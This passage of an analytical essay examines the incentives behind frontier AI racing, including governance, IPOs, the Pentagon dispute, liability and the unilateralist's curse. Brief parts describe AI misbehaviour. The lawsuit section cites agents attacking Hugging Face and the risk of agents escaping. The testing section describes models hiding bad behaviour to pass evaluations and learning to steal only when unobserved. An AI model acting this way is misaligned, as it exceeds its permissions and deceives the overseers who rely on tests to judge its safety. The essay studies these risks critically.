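Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. If Anthropic releases a model too early, its leaders could not blame a shareholder vote. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money.

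Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 14 percent, according to Dina, and both sell it computing power. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but a chip supplier can influence a developer without a vote, as Microsoft did in 2023.

The trust is weaker than its power over the board suggests. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma points out that outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year before they sue, and keep them until the case ends. At Anthropic's size, those shares would cost tens of billions of dollars.

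In practice, managers usually decide whether to proceed with a model. Sharma says Anthropic's published policy on safeguards leaves the final judgement of risk to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risks that other companies create anyway. Managers under commercial pressure are likely to find that claim attractive, so an extra check there is sensible. But Sharma asks who would make sure the company got these approvals before proceeding. He wants companies to name the people who can order a pause or override one, and to set consequences for managers who bypass the rules.

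OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025, and its nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors. The nonprofit can still formally insist on safety. But its directors have known since 2023 that they could lose most of the staff if they dismiss a popular chief executive without a reason employees accept.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September 2026, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI's shares that year. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He also said he was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). If safety was his main reason, OpenAI put off a very large financial gain for it, which the critics would not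 have predicted.

But OpenAI already had other reasons to consider delaying its IPO. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that the company was considering a 2027 listing and that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and wanted a clearer view of its finances. By November it was discussing a deal that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion, which it was trying to finish before Anthropic went public.

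Altman's safety explanation may still be partly true. Friar had left open a listing in 2026, and Altman ruled it out. But he gave up little by doing so, because OpenAI could raise money privately and its valuation was rising.

Staying private may give OpenAI more freedom to slow down, but that alone does not slow research. Private investors want growth too, and much of their money pays for more computing power. OpenAI has separately paused some work on its models over safety concerns. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, says he expects market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

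### Customers, the Pentagon and the price of refusing

After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

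Many consumers took Anthropic's side, and in the days after the refusal its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Downloads are weak evidence of income because many people use the app without paying. But Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so the dispute did not drive most customers away. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that growth came from goodwill and how much from better products. The Pentagon contract had been worth at most $200 million, little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

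The supply-chain designation could cost Anthropic far more than the lost contract. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. It said customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A bank with no objection to Anthropic's principles might still avoid a supplier that the government calls a security risk.

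The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a supply chain risk designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the two courts were considering parallel designations under different laws. Other developers can see that a company may spend most of a year in court for refusing a customer's terms, even if it eventually wins.

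It is also unclear how much the refusal achieved. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic kept its own models out of uses it opposed, but the military soon found another supplier. A developer that delays a model while its rivals carry on has the same problem.

Customers would probably reward a slowdown less than they rewarded this refusal, because the Pentagon dispute gave people a stand they could easily understand and support. If a developer starts a training run six weeks late, most customers won't notice, and those waiting for the new model will be annoyed. Business customers, who provide most of OpenAI's revenue, also have work to finish.

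Caution can also benefit a company, for example by helping it recruit researchers who worry about safety or by making strict new laws less likely. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But a company can impress politicians with a statement as well as with a real delay. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes slowing down, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that they were only trying to shape regulation in their own favour or influence the election.

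### What a court can take

Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

American courts often ask whether a defendant should have foreseen a harm. A developer that expects this question has a reason to test its agents properly and to wait if the tests go badly. But it may also have a reason not to test too thoroughly. If a tester writes a memo warning that agents could escape, a plaintiff can use that memo to show that the company knew of the danger. Courts can weaken the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as carelessness too.

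Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. The table shows the largest share of a harm that each of three companies could cover if it lost everything. It uses the startup's cash, OpenAI's valuation in August and Anthropic's approximate value at its offer price.

| Size of the harm | Startup ($6 million) | OpenAI ($852 billion) | Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60% | 100% | 100% |
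| $1 trillion | Almost nothing | 85% | 100% |
| $16 trillion | Almost nothing | 5% | 9% |

The bottom row uses the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. For a harm of that size, Anthropic would have a financial reason to spend at most about 9 cents to avoid each dollar of expected damage. Even that figure is too high, because the company's value would collapse after such a disaster, long before a court could collect the money. Its shareholders would lose their shares, but the law would normally protect the rest of their wealth.

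Insurers can often cover harms that are too large for one company to pay for, and they can reward careful customers with lower premiums before anything goes wrong. But Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Courts could instead award extra damages for small incidents that might have been much worse. Suppose one incident in 1,000 turns into a $16 trillion disaster, and the company responsible can pay only $1.5 trillion. To make the company bear the full expected cost, a court would have to add about $14.5 billion to the damages for each minor incident, which is the unpaid $14.5 trillion divided by 1,000.

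An American court is unlikely to do this. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, should rarely reach ten times the actual damages. The attack on Hugging Face caused minimal economic damage. Lawyers would also struggle to prove that the chance of disaster was one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

Small companies have even less to fear from large claims, especially when they are running out of money and their founders are most tempted to hurry. After 11 months, the startup with 40 employees has $500,000 left and will probably close if it waits. If it releases an unsafe model that badly hurts people, a court can take little more than that $500,000.

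## The argument that a careful developer should stay in front

A developer with plenty of cash and patient investors may still refuse to slow down because its leaders believe the world is safer with them in front. They expect somebody to build very powerful AI soon, whatever their own company does. They think that if the most careful developer drops back, a less careful one will take the lead and build the technology at about the same time.

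A leading developer can also do things for safety that others can't. Its researchers can study the most capable models, which it might not share with outsiders. Its sales pay for chips and salaries. Politicians have reason to take its advice on regulation seriously, because it knows the technology and would have to obey the rules. A developer that stopped would gradually lose these advantages and, as Dubach puts it in *Two Anthropics*, companies that care less about safety would set the frontier.

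The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this argument in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a company should stop without waiting for its rivals and warn the public. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he wants a fallback in case nobody can arrange one. In the fallback plan, the companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can over the rest. Just short of superintelligence, they stop together and use the lead for alignment research, with help from their very advanced models. They release the result just before a careless rival would overtake them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that keeps racing.

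Anthropic made a related argument in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that the world needs. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it allows the company to keep developing AI, but the conclusion could still be true.

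### The race to the top

Amodei also believes that a successful and careful developer makes its rivals copy its safety practices, which he calls the race to the top. The term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In his November 2026 essay, he explains that Anthropic can influence the industry by publishing safety methods that other companies can use and detailed risk reports that help the public judge the industry. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes press other companies to match what Anthropic does.

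Amodei goes into most detail about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When one of these candidates accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Job candidates who prefer careful developers could plausibly push rivals to take precautions, because good AI researchers are scarce and expensive. If a rival loses three of them because it has no policy to protect whistleblowers, writing one would cost far less than continuing to lose people. But the rival would not delay a new model by six weeks to win the same three researchers, because the delay would cost much more than they are worth to it. Pressure from candidates should therefore spread cheap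 precautions more readily than long delays.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but worries that it could mislead rivals, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that matters little to them. Each safety-minded researcher who chooses Anthropic over a rival also leaves that rival with one fewer employee to argue for caution.

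Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic had earlier said that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled that remark better.

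If a company can influence its rivals from second place, the case for leading depends on how much more influence it would have in first place, and whether that outweighs the extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks it does not. He says Anthropic is racing both to superintelligence and to the top on safety standards, and draws its rivals into both races. In his view even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so rivals who copied them would still not be safe.

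### Have rivals copied anything?

Amodei tells the hiring story without naming a rival or a practice, so outsiders can't check it. A critic offers some support for it, though as an informed opinion rather than a measurement. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices beyond what they would have done anyway.

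Safety frameworks, the policies that match safeguards to a model's capabilities, are a possible example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. This order is consistent with the others copying Anthropic. But the British government had also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example.

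Embedded evaluators raise the same difficulty. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. If other companies now admit evaluators, they may be responding to Anthropic, to the government or to both. Anthropic could still deserve some of the credit, because a government can more easily ask for something that one company already does.

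Rivals can also copy a leader when it lowers its standards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's lapses. Calvin notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if it could not show its models were safe enough. He also says it was the first company to write a second, weaker framework, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. But if Anthropic's example is as powerful as he believes, other companies will find it easier to loosen their own rules.

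### What changes when one company leaves

A developer can be safer than all its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by competing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without it, its rivals would build superintelligence with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If it stays in the race, it has a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a 20 percent risk. The table shows how the overall risk depends on how its presence affects its rivals.

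| What the careful developer does | Risk if it wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the race | – | 30% | 30% |
| Stays, with no effect on others | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| Stays, and everyone hurries more | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| Stays, everyone hurries more, and rivals copy some of its precautions | 25% | 32% | 29% |

If the extra competition adds five percentage points to everyone's risk, the world would be better off without the careful developer. If rivals also copy enough of its precautions to cut their own risk by three points, the careful developer does slightly more good than harm. The argument for staying in front therefore depends on a race to the top, in which rivals copy those precautions, unless the careful developer is far safer than the others or hardly speeds them up.

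Adding a careful developer could speed up the race a lot. In Gan's model, a third, equally careful developer makes a catastrophe much more likely. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that the danger would fall if a company closed, even if its researchers and chips went to its rivals.

The careful developer's advantage could also be small. Grace points out that winning is futile for a safety-minded team that can't make its system safe enough. If the risk were 88 percent with the careful developer's system and 90 percent with anyone else's, it would hardly matter who finished first.

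Much depends on the size of the lead. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it matters most. If that is right, Anthropic's exit would at first set back the most advanced work by only a few weeks, which supports the company's claim that a pause by one developer accomplishes little. But such a short lead would leave almost no time for the safety work in Alexander's fallback plan. A longer lead would make both that plan and a decision by the leader to stop more useful.

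A company can also pause without leaving the race permanently. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), proposes that one frontier developer halt its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others do not pause. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It would lose some ground but also find out whether its rivals were as determined to carry on as it had assumed. In June, by contrast, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. If every developer takes that position and none goes first, they all keep racing.

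### An argument that every rival can make

Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, observes in an open letter to AI researchers (*Bengio*, 2026) that each American company believes it must reach recursive self-improvement first because it alone would use the capability morally. At most one company can be right about this, so the others are racing because of a false belief.

The argument has also helped create new competitors. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving advanced AI to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. A commenter on Akash's *Linkpost*, a forum discussion from the early days of ChatGPT, complained that the front-runners in the race were all AI safety companies.

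In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies a moral test to Alexander's plan by asking whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way. The plan tells people who consider themselves the good side to build dangerous AI as fast as they can, so that they have time to do good before the bad side catches up. If everyone who trusts their own motives did this, they would all race. Buterin finds the same reasoning among American technologists who simply want their own side to dominate.

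Buterin also uses one of Alexander's older ideas against him. Alexander once distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Debate is asymmetric because true claims have better evidence behind them, while violence is symmetric. Buterin doesn't think the plan is an asymmetric weapon.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit all sides. He repeats that he would prefer a pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that those companies might not manage to arrange one.

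Even if every developer claims to be the most responsible, one of them may be right. CA23 thinks Anthropic's current models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. But Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that it was partly luck that the company avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In any case, neither company will give way just because the other considers itself more responsible.

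Believing that rivals are worse can make a race more dangerous, because it makes losing seem worse. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety further when they mind losing more. Grace suggests that people overestimate how much they should mind. She argues that if a rival aligns its AI, the rival's values may not be much worse, since any humans with that much intelligence to help them would probably have a similar chance of building a good future. People who worry about a rival's dictatorial ambitions would disagree, and they would care a great deal about which rival would take the lead.

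### Whether caution survives the effort to keep up

Amodei once said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world. rahulxyz also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI released models with better benchmark results soon after their leaders called for slower progress in September 2026.

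Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its chip design team, and its heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and began before he called for pacing. He listed choices from the past year that were good for safety but against Anthropic's interests. The company supported SB 53, a California safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It also filtered biology questions strictly, delayed Claude Mythos, clashed with the Pentagon, refused to sell to companies based in China, and gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

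Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Both lists can be accurate, because the choices on Amodei's list lost Anthropic money or political goodwill but didn't require it to develop more capable models more slowly. The computing deals and research spending on Calvin's list all help it go faster. Anthropic has therefore kept more of its caution in how it sells its models than in how quickly it builds them.

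In November Anthropic finally accepted some limits on speed, the delay to pre-training and the 14-day waiting period. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks they are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Amodei can answer that other companies would keep going even if Anthropic stopped, but by that reasoning a careful company would never have to slow down much.

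Nate Soares, who has long warned about superintelligence, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts in its favour, but its draft federal bill counts against it because, according to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better.

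### Coxon's resignation and the case for leaving

Employees face the same choice as their companies. Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

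Coxon also said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that his colleagues had accepted the race with something close to resignation and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper later asked Amodei about the danger, Amodei said Coxon had not been mainly concerned about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, according to So8res.

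Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon the next day, saying Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best, though he said it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) gives people like Hubinger reasons to stay. Many talented engineers want to work at the leading companies, so if a worried researcher turns down an alignment job, it will go to someone equally able who doesn't care about human extinction. The worried researcher could have steered the work towards methods that might help with superintelligence. Insiders also have more influence over decisions, and a resignation attracts more attention than a refusal to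 apply. Halberstadt advises people to state publicly, before they join, what would make them leave.

This reasoning is much weaker for a job like Coxon's. A pre-training researcher mainly works to make models more capable, so his departure slows the company down if he is hard to replace and makes little difference to its speed otherwise. Either way, the main loss to safety is his voice inside the company.

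Whether safety staff should work at these companies depends on what their work achieves. Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he says the companies' safety efforts sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship, and do not slow the race enough. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved but also much easier to sell. A researcher whose work mostly makes models easier to sell may do more good elsewhere.

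In October, Bengio urged researchers who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He also has an interest in their leaving, because he needs staff for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI designed to be safe from the start. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Anthropic, with costs of about $15 billion a quarter, spends $200 million in little more than a day. Researchers who move to a nonprofit may therefore have to give up experiments that need a lot of computing power.

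Some safety work depends less on being at a leading developer. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about ten days before Coxon resigned. He says many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He doubts that politicians will restrain the industry while nobody outside it can see what it is doing. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, though evaluators can see only what the companies or the law allow.

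Alexander fears that calls to quit will weaken the careful companies just when the world may need them to be ahead. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare in case a global pause fails. But he expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable calls to stop would do more good than harm even then. Coxon's departure did at least prompt Hubinger to tell the public how far Anthropic was from a solution.

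### Evidence that would show a benefit

A developer that claims its presence makes AI safer could help outsiders test the claim. It could ask candidates to record why they turned down offers from other companies, and let an independent researcher check whether those companies then changed the practices the candidates had mentioned. Rivals' internal documents would be better evidence, especially if they showed that a company adopted a costly precaution because of Anthropic and before any government asked for it.

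The same documents could also show that the strategy did harm, for example if OpenAI brought forward a release or cut testing because Anthropic had pulled ahead. Anyone testing the strategy fairly has to look for such cases as well as for copied precautions, which would count in its favour. Anthropic has an incentive to publicise only the precautions.

Embedded evaluators could check whether the careful developer is more careful than its rivals. They would need to run the same tests at several companies and adjust incident counts for how much each company uses its agents, since a company that runs twice as many agents will have more accidents even if it takes equal care. The results wouldn't establish how safe a superintelligence would be, but a company that did no better than its rivals on today's models would have little reason to expect to do better later.

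Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training is a small test of whether rivals will copy a precaution that slows them down. If they keep to their schedules, that will be evidence for Anthropic's view that a pause by one company mostly changes who leads, though six weeks may be too short for a rival to notice, decide and act.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could make that promise easier to check by naming in advance the test results or incidents that would lead it to stop.

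## How well-meaning people come to different judgements of danger

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely depends on how the company judges safety. Two people can read the same test results, care equally about strangers and still disagree about whether to release a model. They may honestly weigh limited evidence differently, or one of them may stand to gain from a release and be biased by that without noticing. New evidence should narrow an honest disagreement, but a biased person can interpret it in the same biased way.

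### Why passing a test proves little

Developers mostly judge a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes several problems with this. A model that hid its bad behaviour would pass the same tests as a model that behaved well, just as the cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. Developers can also study only AI systems that humans control, which may reveal little about what those systems would do if they could take control. King Lear faced a similar problem when he had to decide how much power to give each daughter by watching how they behaved while he still held it. Finally, results from today's models may not apply to more capable ones, much as experiments on mice can mislead doctors.

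Fixing the faults that tests reveal can make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose a model steals money during a test, its developer trains it not to, and later tests find fewer thefts. The training may have removed the tendency to steal, or it may have taught the model to steal only when nobody is likely to notice. Two colleagues in an imagined debate on Cold Takes look at a chart on which incidents become rarer as models become more powerful. One extends the line and concludes that a powerful enough model will essentially never cause an incident. The other suspects that the models are getting better at avoiding detection. The chart fits both explanations, so the colleagues could keep disagreeing in good faith.

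A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If each frontier model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 95 percent chance of releasing 50 models without a catastrophe. If each model's risk were 1 in 100,000, that chance would be 99.95 percent. Fifty safe releases therefore do little to show which risk estimate is right, even though one is a hundred times higher than the other.

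Risk can grow a lot without anyone taking a step that looks reckless. Suppose a company's first model carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, and each later model carries a quarter more risk than the one before. The company approves each model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, which caused no trouble. By the 21st model the risk is 8.7 percent, which nobody would have accepted at the start. The chance that at least one of the 21 models causes a catastrophe is 36 percent. The company could instead compare each model with a fixed limit, but it would have to measure the risk well enough to know when it had reached that limit.

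### Amodei, Hubinger and Lifland

Estimates vary enormously because there is so little to measure. Cold Takes puts the range for the risk from misaligned AI at about 1 to 99 percent.

Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Hubinger's extinction estimate, above 10 percent within a decade, sounds much gloomier. But he considers today's models low-risk, and his estimate concerns superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a report from the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. News outlets also presented the estimate differently. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, described it as the risk without proper safeguards, while McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance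 to 'kill all humans'*, attached no such condition.

Amodei and Hubinger may disagree less than their words suggest, because Amodei describes how low the risk could go if the world makes the right choices, while Hubinger estimates how high it is likely to be. Suppose the right choices would leave a 1 percent risk and the wrong ones a 20 percent risk. Someone who thinks the world has an even chance of choosing well would put the overall risk at 10.5 percent, and could agree with both men.

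Lifland thinks the safety work needs many years of slowdown, which is harder to reconcile with Amodei's view. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous".

Much therefore depends on how far AI can speed up safety research. Suppose the remaining work would take people ten years, and AI could do all of it ten times faster. It would then take one year, which fits Amodei's view. But if half of those ten years went to people checking results, which AI couldn't speed up, the work would still take five and a half years. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence before, so neither man can settle the matter with a past case. When using the inequality to decide whether a delay is worthwhile, they would enter different values for how much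 risk a year of waiting removes.

Lifland also expects unavoidable arguments over whether to block particular models, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather let the government decide than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities accurately.

### The unilateralist's curse

Honest disagreement is dangerous when any one of several developers can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the developer that most underestimates the harm then tends to be the one that acts. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

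In their model, *N* developers consider the same step. Each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, but each estimates its value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. It rises to 65 percent with ten developers and 88 percent with twenty.

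The developers in this model care only about the common good, and they are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Their average estimate would be fairly accurate, and more so with more developers. But the most hopeful developer decides what happens, and the most hopeful estimate gets less accurate as developers are added.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be an example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in other scientists and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He decided too late that he had overestimated the German threat, and so left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

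A developer can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it should believe if no other developer were willing to proceed. In one version of the model, if only one developer can act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate of the value of doing so is above zero. If two developers can act, each should wait until its estimate is above zero by about half the size of a typical error, and if four can, by a whole typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that whether the curse affects those who can act alone depends on how they reason.

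The developers could also decide by majority vote. If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly favouring the step, the chance that at least three do so is under 1 percent. But the curse can also prevent a beneficial pause. If the pause needed the consent of all five, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 41 percent of the time.

Acting alone sometimes does good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such mavericks may have helped humanity overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more strongly, and notes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. The case for acting alone is weaker when the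 action could cause a catastrophe, because a company that wrongly holds back can go ahead a few months later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

### When developers share evidence

The 41 percent figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. Real developers read much of the same research and train their models in broadly similar ways, so they will often be wrong together. Suppose that all five reach the same judgement in some share of cases, with a 10 percent chance that it is wrong, and judge independently in the rest.

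| Share of cases in which all five judge alike | At least one wrongly goes ahead | A majority is wrong | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Half | 25% | 5.4% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If developers rely on the same evidence, one of them is less likely to make a mistake the others avoid, but they are much more likely to all make the same mistake. A vote gives little protection against a shared mistake, and there may be no developer left to warn the others.

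Sharing evidence may also help by making each developer more accurate. If it cut the chance of error for each of five developers from 10 to 2 percent, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be about 10 percent, even if their errors stayed independent. Developers may still withhold evidence for fear of spurring on their rivals.

People who share their information may still disagree about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreements often survive thorough briefings and long discussion. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must agree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates, but people start from different assumptions.

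Each developer also earns more, at least for a while, if it judges its model safe enough to sell. This shared financial interest could push all their errors in the same direction.

### Same facts, different roles

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a well-known 1993 experiment on how people's interests affect their judgement. Researchers gave 160 students the same file on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a traffic accident. They randomly assigned each student to play the motorcyclist or the driver. Each student then predicted how much a judge would award and said what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement.

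On average, the students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver did, and put the fair settlement $17,709 higher. The judge awarded $30,560, so the gap in predictions was nearly half the award. Each side remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. Pairs whose predictions were further apart took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

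Stubbornness could explain why people who predicted a good result for themselves also refused to settle. A 1995 version of the experiment tested that explanation by changing when students learned their roles. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Some students knew their roles from the start, while others learned them only after reading the case file and making their predictions, so they could not read it with a side in mind. Those who knew from the start settled less often. The stakes were tiny, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to the students and an accurate prediction earning them another dollar.

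Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this version of the experiment on computers. Students who learned their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and one statistical test favoured no effect at all. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, partly because differences in how students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than its size.

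Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce this bias. They gave the accident case to 98 business students and asked about half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. With the list, the two sides' predictions differed by $4,676 on average and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with $21,783 and 35 percent without it. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

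### From students to AI companies

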